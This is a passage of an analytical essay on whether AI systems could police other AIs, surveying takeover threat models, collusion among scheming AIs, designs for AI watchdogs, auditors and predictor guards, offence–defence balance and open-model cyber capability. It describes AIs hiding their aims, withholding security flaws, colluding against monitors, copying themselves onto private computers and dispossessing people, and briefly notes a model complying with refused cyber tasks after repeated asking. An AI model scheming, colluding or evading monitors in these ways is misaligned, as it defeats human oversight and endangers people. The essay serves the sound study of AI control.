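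The essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* accepts the exotic arguments about AIs that read each other's code, but holds that the danger doesn't depend on them. It may be enough that the strong can negotiate with each other much faster than with the weak. In its main example, two industrial nations that hate each other want the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation into a trap if the other will protect his people. The offer is sensible and the nation he approaches considers it, but the two nations meet many times before his next meeting. They use his offer as a bargaining chip, both learn what he proposed, and the other nation makes a better offer than he could. The two nations then divide the land without him.

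Colonial powers often behaved like this, and so do oligarchs who fear each other but jointly exploit a country. But Siam kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina, though it had to give up territory to both empires. A weak party can survive if each of its strong neighbours would rather leave it alone than let the other have it. Rival AIs would need a similar reason to leave people in place.

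Economics offers a more general argument for compromise. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a participant objects that war usually costs more than trade, so rational parties with good information should settle. The usual economic models already treat the parties as completely selfish, so misaligned aims alone don't explain why AIs would fight.

This argument works, but the terms of the settlement matter. Suppose the AIs would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a fraction d of what there was to take. If each side cares only about its expected share, both prefer peace when people's share lies between

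(1 − p)(1 − d) and 1 − p(1 − d).

If a war with the AIs would destroy a tenth of everything and each side is equally likely to win, a settlement that avoids the war would leave people with between 45% and 55%. If the AIs have a 95% chance of winning, people would keep between 4.5% and 14.5%. People now own nearly everything, so they could lose most of it without a war. The settlement also may not last. If the AIs expect to be stronger next year, they have a reason to renegotiate it then, and people have a reason to fight before that happens.

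### Order among AIs, without people

Hanson and Assadi would answer that a bargain at human expense teaches every AI that it may be the next victim.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs who saw humans lose their property would not conclude that they could be next. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he is a thief who will rob you next, because your property rules cover farmers but not hens. AIs could agree to respect one another's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. They would then have strong laws and active police, but the fear of being next would not lead them to protect human owners.

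The supplement first argues that there may not be a society of AIs. One AI might get ahead and dominate the rest, or several might merge to avoid losses from competing. But if many remain, they may be able to establish trust in ways that people can't. They might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can see that they are honest. Two AIs could also supervise the construction of a third that both trust to represent them. People couldn't safely join an agreement made in these ways, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

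To show why existing law wouldn't save people, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a city where mice own most of the property. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board marked with the options, and the law requires the human residents to obey. Nobody could predict exactly when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but the humans would very likely hold the power soon.

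The mouse city illustrates well the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares expect between AI and people. It is less convincing as an argument that such a gap must lead to dispossession, because the mice played no part in making the humans. People shape AI systems by training them, and the optimists hope to train them to like obeying the law. The law would survive even a very large gap if training worked that well, but otherwise it is hard to see what people could do to prevent dispossession.

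Carlsmith raises a similar worry in his essay on Hanson, part of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He says Hanson takes it too much for granted that law and social pressure will still protect people from murder or violent overthrow "if the AIs have most of the hard power", meaning the ability to compel others by force. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that AIs will learn to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that their values will resemble human ones. Carlsmith is pointing out a missing step in Hanson's argument, not trying to prove that the law would fail.

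The missing step matters especially for AI police. Law restrains the strong only when somebody can enforce it on them. At present, a general who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Each time a government replaces a human officer, investigator or soldier with an AI, it moves some hard power to AI systems. An AI police force strong enough to stop any rogue AI could also overthrow the government that built it. This is no problem if the force is loyal, but if it behaves well only because someone else can punish it, that punishment would have to come from other AIs, which may see people merely as a resource.

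People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. AIs that are much better at business could use manipulative advertising, contracts with unpleasant small print, and lobbying to change the rules. One critic compares this to the enclosures in England, which peaked between about 1760 and 1830, when landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common. The villagers lost their way of life, and most of them remained poor, landless workers until they died. Enclosure has its defenders because the economy did well and living standards eventually rose for all classes, but many of the people who benefited were not the villagers who had been harmed.

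The enclosure of common land is a difficult case for the optimists because the state upheld the law, enforcing the new property rights against those who resisted. AI police could enforce the law just as correctly while people signed away, sold or lost in court nearly everything they owned. Hanson expects people to keep at least their savings, but a law that AIs can rewrite doesn't guarantee that.

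### Pensioners and farm animals

Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether AI law would cover people. Pessimists compare people to farm animals. Humans have excellent systems of property, but they take animals' land, labour and bodies because animals can't resist and no powerful party gains by including them in those systems. Optimists compare people to pensioners. A frail pensioner can't resist a burglar and no longer produces anything, but the police protect her savings. The same is true of many disabled people and of rich people who live off their investments.

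The optimists conclude that membership in the property system, not strength or usefulness, decides how a group is treated. Pensioners belong to it, while farm animals do not. People would start inside it because they wrote the laws and hold the titles. The optimists also expect AIs to prefer an inclusive system, because a form of money or property becomes more useful when more parties accept it.

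The pensioner does show that people needn't work to keep their property. But the reasons working adults protect her don't all apply to AIs. Working adults expect to grow old themselves and want to be safe when they do. AIs won't become human, although Assadi hopes that their fear of becoming obsolete will have the same effect. Pensioners also have children and friends who work, vote and care about them. When the Nazis murdered people with severe mental illness and other disabilities, some of the opposition came from their families. AIs wouldn't care about people as relatives do unless somebody had solved at least part of the alignment problem.

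Rich people who live off their investments can't buy their way out of human society, so they have to submit to governments and tolerate their neighbours. To become strong, states have also had to give ordinary citizens some power and education. An AI economy that didn't need human workers or soldiers would remove both pressures.

Neither side has to rely on the example of animals, because people have often denied other people legal protection. In America, slavery coexisted with secure property and the rule of law among white people from the 1700s to the middle of the 1800s. Slaveholders didn't fear that if they took a black man's labour, their neighbours would be encouraged to take the slaveholders' labour too, because everyone could see which people the law protected. Married women worked and had relatives who loved them, but they still lost rights under coverture, a legal doctrine that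 put a wife's property under her husband's control.

These cases are stronger evidence for the pessimists than the examples of hens or mice. The excluded people were as intelligent as those who excluded them, so a law can leave people out even without a large gap in ability. Humans and AIs would also be at least as easy to tell apart as races or sexes. Optimists can take some comfort from the end of slavery and coverture in most places, but ending them took the help of people inside the system who sided with those outside it. AIs with no concern for people might never do that.

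The optimists' best remaining argument is that AIs would have to change a system that already includes people. Unlike animals, people own property, and it is mixed up with everyone else's in companies, loans and pension funds. Removing all human claims at once could cause chaos in an economy that depended on them. This protects people for as long as the AIs use the same banks, courts and companies. AIs with their own currency and registers could drop human claims with much less disruption.

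### If AIs are only somewhat more capable than people

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly about superintelligence. The first AIs to do serious work policing other AIs may be much less capable, perhaps somewhat better than the best people at most office work, and people may still be able to follow much of what they do. Some of the pessimists' claims hold up better than others for AIs at that level.

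The claim about shared aims depends very little on superintelligence. An AI doesn't need superhuman ability to recognise that another instance of the same model shares its aims, or to ignore what that instance is doing. It does need to hide its aims and wait, and people would find its mistakes more easily than a superintelligence's. But a police force that relied on one scheming model could fail even if no AI invented a weapon or a new kind of contract.

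The claim that rival AIs would strike a bargain is weakened the most if the AIs are only slightly above human level. Yudkowsky himself says that verifying another AI's commitments by checking its design is beyond human-level intelligence. AIs slightly above that level would probably have to conspire as people do, by making contact, guessing whom to trust and risking exposure by informers. People could record their messages and reward an AI that reported an offer to conspire. The AIs could still communicate much faster than people could listen, and human plotters have managed coups without that advantage. Even so, setting different AIs to watch one another has its best chance of working at this stage.

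Excluding people from the law's protection takes power more than intelligence. Slaveholders needed guns and a government, but they didn't need to be cleverer than the people they enslaved. AIs that are somewhat more capable than people may still depend on them to mine copper, repair power lines and guard the data centres, so excluding people openly would be risky for the AIs. AIs could start dispossessing people gradually before then, since they would only need to be better than people at contracts, lobbying and persuasion, and some AI owners would gladly help.

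How long AIs remain at this level also matters. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger, predicts that AI will pass through it quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Critics reply that Go is unusual, and that in chess, mathematics and programming, AI did not far surpass people as soon as it could do the work at all. One of them, who takes the danger seriously, thinks that three years of roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. People could use those years to study AIs that could not yet overpower them, and to put many of those AIs to work on safety. That work would be worth much less if the AIs doing it were schemers.

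## The case for AI enforcers designed to check one another

Some researchers accept much of what the pessimists say and still think AI policing could work. They assume that any single enforcer AI might be a schemer, and look for ways to arrange roles, information and rewards so that even schemers would do honest police work, or look for a kind of AI that has nothing to scheme for. People would have to build these arrangements deliberately, and their designers disagree about how hard that would be.

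### Making a conspiracy difficult

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to treating AIs as a single side opposed to humanity. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing a large task among many AI systems, much as an organisation divides it among departments. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, and specialised agents carry it out in small steps. Other systems monitor the budget and legal compliance and report to people. No system runs the whole task, so people don't have to trust any one of them.

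The obvious danger is that the systems conspire. Drexler lists six conditions that make this harder:

1. The conspiracy has to include many AIs.
2. It fails unless all of them join.
3. The AIs have different histories and aims, and some have opposing tasks.
4. They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
5. Each AI makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do.
6. The AIs don't share knowledge of their strategic situation.

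Using more AIs helps prevent a plot among them only if a single refusal can stop it. Suppose each of 20 AIs would independently join with a probability of 80%. The chance that all 20 join is about 1%. But if any three could carry out the plot and the others couldn't stop them, at least three would almost certainly join, and adding more AIs would make that even more likely. Drexler therefore wants many critics to examine each answer, so that any one of them could expose a deception.

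The 1% figure also assumes that the AIs decide independently. Twenty copies of one model might all join or all refuse, which is why Drexler wants AIs with different training and different tasks. Experiments are needed to determine whether models from different developers differ enough.

Limits on AIs' communication and memory make a conspiracy among them harder to sustain. Members of a human cartel meet, watch one another's prices and punish those who cheat. An AI that answers one question and never learns what the others answered can't do any of this. If it also doesn't know how many other AIs there are or what they want, it can't work out whether joining a plot is safe.

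Drexler thinks developers would do most of this anyway for commercial reasons, because several competing proposals give better answers than one and a fixed model without memory gives more stable results. This part of his argument is much less convincing now that developers have commercial reasons to give AIs memory and shared tools. OpenAI's agents of 2026, for example, carried notes forward through long tasks and used a shared repository as a message board. Nobody had built them to Drexler's design, so they don't refute it.

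Drexler's design also suits some kinds of police work better than others. He developed it for systems that answer questions, and it would fit an AI that decides whether one piece of code is safe to release. But a detective who follows a suspect for months needs a memory, and investigators on the same case have to share evidence. Drexler assumes that people can control what information the AIs receive in training and in use, and long investigations make that much harder. He also accepts that well-behaved AI would not protect anyone from people who deploy AI incompetently or maliciously.

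### Rewarding AIs for exposing one another

Holden Karnofsky, who developed his plan while co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relies more on rewards. His *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to steal the money, and the child can't tell which. One hope is that the applicants could assess one another, so the child would only have to check basic facts.

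Karnofsky (2022) applies this at greater length to a fictional company called Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* Magma expects to be able to build world-transforming AI within a year, and then has six months to two years for safety measures before a rival is likely to deploy something similar. Karnofsky calls one of its main tools "AI checks and balances".

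Karnofsky's simplest example is an AI that searches for security flaws in software. Many flaws are easy to recognise but hard to exploit immediately, so an AI with its own aims might keep quiet about one until it had collected enough others. He would train separate AIs and reward them only for finding and fixing flaws. Such an AI would earn the most reward by revealing flaws, and would do very badly if it revealed none.

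He would also run several flaw-finders and reward each for flaws the others missed. A finder that hides a flaw risks losing both the secret and the reward. If four other finders each have an independent 30% chance of discovering the flaw, it stays secret only 24% of the time.

Auditors work on the same principle. The AI under audit earns rewards for answers that people rate highly, while the auditor earns them for convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. The auditor only has to notice the same opportunities for deception as the AI it audits, so it needn't be more capable. Karnofsky thinks an AI that thinks in a similar way has an advantage over people in noticing them.

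This conflicts with Drexler's advice, because an AI that reasons like the one it checks is good at catching it but also likely to collude with it. Karnofsky would use a mixture of checkers. Some would be smaller than others or would lack some randomly chosen facts. Some could examine the internal workings of the AIs they check. Some would face heavy penalties for false alarms, and others for missing a problem. A rogue AI would have to fool or recruit all of them.

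Karnofsky sees two main ways this could fail. People may be unable to judge who is right when one AI accuses another and the accused denies it, or the AIs may cooperate against people. An AI critic might notice that a plan would take power away from people, but also that whichever AIs end up in charge would reward it for keeping quiet. Weaker critics might not foresee the reward, but they might also miss the danger. The best hope is a critic that sees the danger and doesn't want the reward, perhaps because it cares only about the next few hours. Both failures might appear only after the system had worked well on less capable AIs.

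He expects some benefit even if the AIs collude, because flaw-finders colluding with a rogue AI would still have to report some real flaws, although they could hide the most important ones. He also argues that Magma doesn't need a perfect system, since even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce what an AI gains from it.

Two critics dispute that last claim in a published reply. In their example, supervisors think they catch half of all deceptions of a certain kind but really catch 5%. Each deception gains an AI 10 points, so the supervisors set a penalty of 30, expecting a deceptive AI to lose 15 points on average. The AI actually loses 1.5, and deterring it would take a penalty above 200. Supervisors also punish honest work by mistake. If that happens 2% of the time, an honest AI facing a penalty of 200 loses an average of 4 points per task, and an AI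 that earns only 3 points per task would do better to refuse all work.

This is a good objection to relying on harsher penalties. It applies less to the flaw-finders, because people can test whether a reported flaw is real and so rarely punish an honest report.

The same critics think the danger of collusion depends on what the AIs want. If each wants something for itself, Magma could divide a fixed total reward in proportion to the flaws each AI finds, so that one AI's gain is another's loss. If the AIs care about the state of the world, and each expects other AIs to reason as it does, the critics know of no promising remedy short of making the AIs less capable. They also doubt that arguments between AIs reliably lead to the truth. One critic put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe with all its measures combined at 25%, and the other put it at 56%.

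Another critic objects that companies and governments already use Karnofsky's tools, such as supervisors, review boards and restricted access, yet human institutions as a whole have increased the risk of global catastrophe. This is a fair warning about competing institutions, but a weak objection to checks within a single institution. Auditors do catch fraud, but no auditor has power over all the states racing to build weapons.

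### An AI police force

The proposal closest to an actual police force is in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and several British industries already require one. One of the paper's arguments is modeled on governments that guard against coups by making their security forces watch one another.

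In this scheme, "worker" AIs do ordinary jobs and "watchdog" AIs monitor them. A watchdog earns a reward for convincingly demonstrating that a worker or another watchdog has attempted something forbidden. People punish a watchdog whose accusation is invalid or unjustified.

Any such arrangement requires developers to understand the AIs' incentives well enough to predict whether they will conspire. For the police force, Clymer and colleagues add two requirements: people must be able to verify the watchdogs' accusations reliably, and watchdogs and workers must not coordinate to get higher rewards. To prevent coordination, they suggest versions of Drexler's conditions: training the AIs to have unrelated goals and arranging the work so that many of them would have to join any plot.

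They also describe the kind of AI that would be easiest to police. Imagine one that cares only about its next reward, a number between 0 and 1 that people control. People set the number to 0.9 by default, raise it towards 1 for good work, and cut it to 0 if they catch the AI attempting something forbidden. If P is the chance of being caught, and success would bring the maximum reward, an attempt is worth 1 − P. It pays only when

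1 − P > 0.9, or P < 0.1.

A 10% chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter it, whereas the far more ambitious AI in the earlier example needed a 60% chance of failure. But developers would first have to establish that an AI's wants really are modest, and Clymer and colleagues admit that such claims about motives are hard to justify. They consider the police force practical to set up but rate it as only a moderately strong argument for safety, and they warn that strongly superhuman AIs might escape the incentives altogether.

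Human enforcers can be corrupted too. Clymer and colleagues asked thirty people what they would do if a misaligned AI threatened to make them suffer later, and 17% said they would not report it. Two said they would help a powerful misaligned AI steal a thumb drive from an office. Thirty people's answers about an imaginary threat prove little, but imperfect AI enforcers could still compare well with human ones.

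### Methods from the fight against cartels

Governments have long encouraged conspirators to betray each other. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for running a cartel. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel to the authorities. Such leniency gives each cartel member a reason to confess before the others do.

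Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, consider how leniency and other methods against collusion would work on AIs. The first AI to report a conspiracy and hand over its records would receive immunity, and later informers less leniency. Separate whistleblower AIs could earn rewards only for detecting collusion. For AIs that set prices, they cite a proposal to guarantee the income of the first one to break a cartel by cutting its price, with money paid only if the others retaliate. In theory, each AI would then rush to cut its price first, which would restore competition without anyone having to pay out the guarantee.

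Sanctions would include lower rewards, loss of tools or memory, and temporary or permanent exclusion from the system. In one simulated market that Idowu and colleagues discuss, pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for high prices rose. Audits would combine constant automated monitoring with random inspections, so that an AI couldn't behave well only when it expected scrutiny. Regulators sometimes rotate their staff to keep them from getting too close to the industry they oversee, and developers could likewise keep changing which AIs monitor which others.

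AIs differ from truck manufacturers in ways that weaken several of these methods. A developer could change a banned model by 1% and release it under a new name. A human whistleblower brings emails and documents, but an AI might offer only a probability or an unclear account of its internal workings. AIs might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Others might have learned to keep prices high without any plan, so they would have nothing to confess. The methods can also interfere with each other. Restricting communication makes it harder for AIs to conspire, but may also stop an AI from reporting a conspiracy.

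Leniency worked on MAN because the company wanted to keep its money, but it wouldn't sway copies of a scheming AI that share a goal. Random audits and rotation look more promising there because they can expose evidence even if no AI confesses. But rotation helps only if the replacement differs from the AI it replaces. Idowu and colleagues also didn't test the full set of methods in experiments.

### A guard without goals

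In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a guard called a Scientist AI, designed to have no goals that could lead it to betray people. It would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. When another AI proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. If a rule was ambiguous and some interpretations suggested harm, the guard could point towards the safest option. A second Scientist AI could check the first when the stakes were high.

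The guard would have to estimate the probability of rare events very accurately. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, then each day it has about a 1% chance of causing one. A guard that couldn't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion would either allow far too many risky actions or block nearly everything.

The harder task is to stop the predictor from developing goals during training. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in 2025, addressed this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the method depends on two choices. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without absorbing the writers' goals and biases as facts.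 Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world, which LawZero calls consequence invariance.

A bank run shows why this second choice matters. Suppose a system earns a reward whenever its published forecasts come true. It could learn to forecast that a healthy bank will collapse, which would frighten customers into withdrawing their money and cause the bank to fail. Consequence invariance removes the reward for causing the collapse.

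The safety argument is that the predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training doesn't push it to do this, and under the paper's conditions such a predictor is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the weaker claim that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. A guard of this kind should therefore refuse any action unless it is confident that the action is safe.

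LawZero says that this argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover human misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The gap for agents is serious for police work, because an AI that searches for suspects, collects evidence and shuts down computers is an agent. The argument does fit a guard that only flags dangerous actions. LawZero would have separate, auditable code handle actions, which could work for simple decisions such as blocking a payment, but a long investigation would need much more.

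The guard must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the trusted system is equally capable and probably costs about as much to run. It also gives a mathematical argument that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than the filter.

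The question about cost is a good one for a company that controls both systems, but it matters less for police, who have to deal with AIs that other people built. The result on filtering matters more, because a rogue AI may need to find only one harmful action that the guard allows. Still, a guard that blocks most attempts would make a takeover harder.

Researchers were still building Scientist AI in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so there is no finished system to settle the matter. Bengio doesn't treat it as a complete answer. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused for political reasons, and in a later interview with CBS News, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he called for a halt to the development of ever more capable AI.

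### Fixed rules at machine speed

Some policing doesn't require an intelligent system. For example, a simple program can check whether a payment exceeds an AI agent's limit. Such a program has no aims, so it can't sympathise with a suspect or accept a bribe.

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed a legal system for AI agents that would use automatic checks. They think courts alone act too slowly to govern agents. California, for example, didn't file its lawsuit over the July intrusion into Hugging Face and other alleged OpenAI attacks until 16 November.

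Their system starts with a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified person or organisation. Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Each registry entry carries digital legal instruments that govern the agent and can incorporate the laws that apply to its actions. Software evaluates these instruments when the agent acts. Organisations would admit only registered agents. If an agent misbehaves, a "legal kill switch" can revoke its authority.

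A registry would help in the imagined case of the household assistant only if the assistant's copies had registered too. It would help most with ordinary offences by agents whose owners want to stay within the law.

The system provides for both fixed clauses and "semantic evaluation", which assesses what something means. How much it would rely on each depends on the law in question. Fixed rules can check an agent's registration, its spending limit, the systems it may enter and whether anyone has revoked its authority. They aren't enough to decide whether an email is fraudulent or a contract is unfair. That takes judgment, and if an AI does the judging, the worries about shared flaws and collusion return.

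Most preparations for a takeover would probably take judgement to detect. Renting computers, hiring contractors and buying laboratory equipment are all legal, and a fixed rule applied to each purchase separately might allow them all. A rule could flag unusually large purchases of computing power, but a patient rogue AI could divide them among several agents. Fixed rules are still valuable because they leave fewer cases for judges and make evasion harder. They also need careful protection, since a rogue AI that found a flaw in the checking software could get past it without having to persuade anyone.

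A rogue AI also has little reason to register. If it runs on stolen computers, revoking its authority won't switch it off, although the AI may lose honest customers and suppliers. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits, and warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. They also leave open a formal account of the attacks the system must withstand and tests of whether it works, both of which are important for any police system.

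### Which premise each design supports

Most of the designs try to keep enforcers from siding with offenders. None makes the enforcers' AI stronger or available sooner, although Karnofsky says Magma's safe AIs, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful as the unsafe AIs others deploy.

| Design | Premise it tries to secure | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
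| Many different AIs with limited communication (Drexler) | Enforcers don't side with offenders; different training also makes shared failure less likely | People control what the AIs know and whom they can reach |
| Flaw-finders and auditors (Karnofsky) | Enforcers don't side with offenders; people can tell whether enforcement works | Revealing problems pays better than hiding them; people can referee disputes |
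| Watchdogs and workers (Clymer and colleagues) | Enforcers don't side with offenders | Developers understand the AIs' motives; people can verify accusations |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Enforcers don't side with offenders; people can trust their reports | Training creates no hidden goals; the guard is as capable as the AI it checks |
| Sanctions, leniency and audits (Idowu and colleagues) | Enforcers don't side with offenders | AIs keep a stable identity and care about penalties; people can check reports |
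| Registry, legal limits and revocation (Blycha and colleagues) | People can tell who is responsible for an agent and whether it had authority to act | Agents register, and others refuse to deal with those that don't |

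## Will the enforcers have strong enough AI, in time?

Even a well-designed police force of AIs will fail if the offenders have much stronger AI, or get strong AI a year before the police do. Optimists expect the defenders to stay ahead because governments and large companies have more money and computers than lawbreakers. LeCun thought that publishing AI models would keep the defenders ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, where LeCun then worked, gave a more specific reason.

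### More computers on the side of the law

In a 2024 essay in favour of open-source AI, Zuckerberg wrote that institutions "with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors with less compute". According to TIME, he made this conditional on everyone having access to similar generations of models, which he expected open publication to ensure.

He had human offenders in mind, but his argument also applies to a rogue AI. If the police and the rogue AI run equally good models, the side with more computing power can run more copies and give each one longer to think. This is an advantage in work that copies can divide among themselves, such as reading logs or searching software for security flaws.

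If the defenders and a rogue AI both search the same software at random, and the defenders search 100 times as fast, they have a 99% chance of finding any particular flaw first. But if the software has 100 flaws, and any one of them would let the rogue AI in, the defenders have only a 37% chance of finding every flaw before the rogue AI does. Searching 1,000 times as fast raises that to about 90%. More computing power therefore helps a great deal, but the defenders need an enormous lead. They also have to repair each flaw on every machine, which often takes longer than finding it.

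A rogue AI may not be short of computing power either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, which has more computing power than most governments. A dangerous AI might also need very little. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a small computer could in principle be enough, although nobody knows when engineers could build one. Enforcers would find it much harder to locate a rogue AI running on a small computer than one that needed a data centre.

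Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected in the TIME article that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use open models to stay in power. This danger is separate from AI takeover, but anyone who wants large institutions to have the most computing power has to accept some of that risk.

Zuckerberg's position has shifted. By July 2025 he had become more careful about which models Meta would publish (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he again argued for open publication in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. This time he worried that rival developers were building AI mainly for companies and governments, and that if they led, power would shift from individuals to large institutions (Fortune, 2026). In 2024 he had relied on the superior resources of large institutions to keep everyone safe. The two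 views are compatible only if institutions have enough of an advantage to police everyone else but not enough to dominate them, and it is hard to see who would maintain that balance.

### Offence and defence

How large a lead the defenders need depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the relative cost of attacking and of stopping an attack. Let A be the resources a rogue AI puts into an attack, D the resources of the defenders, and k the amount the defenders must spend to cancel one unit of attack. The defenders hold out if

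D > kA.

Zuckerberg's argument is about D and A, but Yoshua Bengio's reply is mostly about k. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio considers the claim that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He doubts that an owner's good intentions guarantee that the AI will behave well. He also points out that k differs between weapons and that the attacker chooses which weapon to use.

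Suppose k is 2 for attacks on software and 200 for attacks with a virus. Defenders with 100 times the rogue AI's resources would easily protect their software but would lose to the virus. Bengio considers biological weapons a prime candidate for this kind of attack, because an attacker can develop them quietly and release them all at once, and people then die while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons, partly because a germ can infect the side that released it and can mutate beyond any cure prepared in advance. That risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

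An AI that still needed people to run power stations would put itself at risk by releasing a virus, though. Making a virus also takes equipment, materials and usually human helpers, so Barak's argument about burglar alarms applies in the defenders' favour, but only until the virus is released. Defence against biological attack depends heavily on watching laboratories and suppliers and on preparing protective equipment in advance, and people can do both before they have very strong AI.

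Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Byrnes asks whether well-behaved AGIs could protect everyone from AGIs that had escaped human control. If one escaped AGI could do irreparable damage, the defenders might have to stop every attempt, for as long as anyone could build an AGI. They might also have to break the law.

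To see the legal difficulty, suppose a rogue AI has copied itself onto 10,000 private computers in forty countries. An enforcer AI might be able to break into all of them and delete the copies within an hour, but in most of those countries this would be a crime. Asking forty courts for permission would give the rogue AI weeks to move. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on when enforcers may enter private computers, but an AI would then have standing permission to break into computers around the world, which would be dangerous if it turned out to be disloyal.

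*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion from the more hopeful assumption that AGIs obey their owners. It argues that once many people have AGIs, the first to attack will probably win, by hiding while their AGI rapidly improves itself. A later note in the essay predicts that the first groups to control AGI will foresee this and probably take drastic action to prevent others from getting it, even at considerable risk. The enforcers would then be disarming everyone who might become an offender instead of catching offenders, and whoever controls them would already have taken over a good part of the world.

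The essay's argument depends on AI improving so fast, and hiding being so easy, that the first attacker is nearly certain to win. Otherwise, potential attackers have to weigh what they could gain against the risk of losing, and that risk may deter them. Police could make hiding harder by keeping track of large computers.

History is little help in estimating k. Some people argue from fairly steady rates of death in war that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that combat deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because easy attack should cause more wars but easy defence should make wars last longer, as in the First World War, which killed millions. Changes in territory may be a better guide, and over the long run the most powerful states have controlled more and more territory. This supports Zuckerberg's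 view that the side with the most resources tends to win, which would not reassure someone who expects AIs to eventually have the most resources.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The available measurements of who is ahead compare open AI models with closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. If the police have the best closed models and offenders have only open ones, the gap between the two is the police's lead.

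Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests of ability, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The gap varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Comparisons on private tests suggest that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though some of that difference could come from companies that host open models badly.

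Cyber ability matters for policing AI systems, and open models trail the best closed models at it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

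AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how far an AI can get when nobody tries to stop it, but enforcement also depends on how well defenders can stop it.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders who have the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before comparable open models arrive. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models continued to follow four to seven months behind, they would have reached that level between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match those jumps. If they do, nobody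 will be able to monitor every copy, ban a user or withdraw the model. Such models also have weak safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused some cyber tasks, AISI asked it again a few times and it complied.

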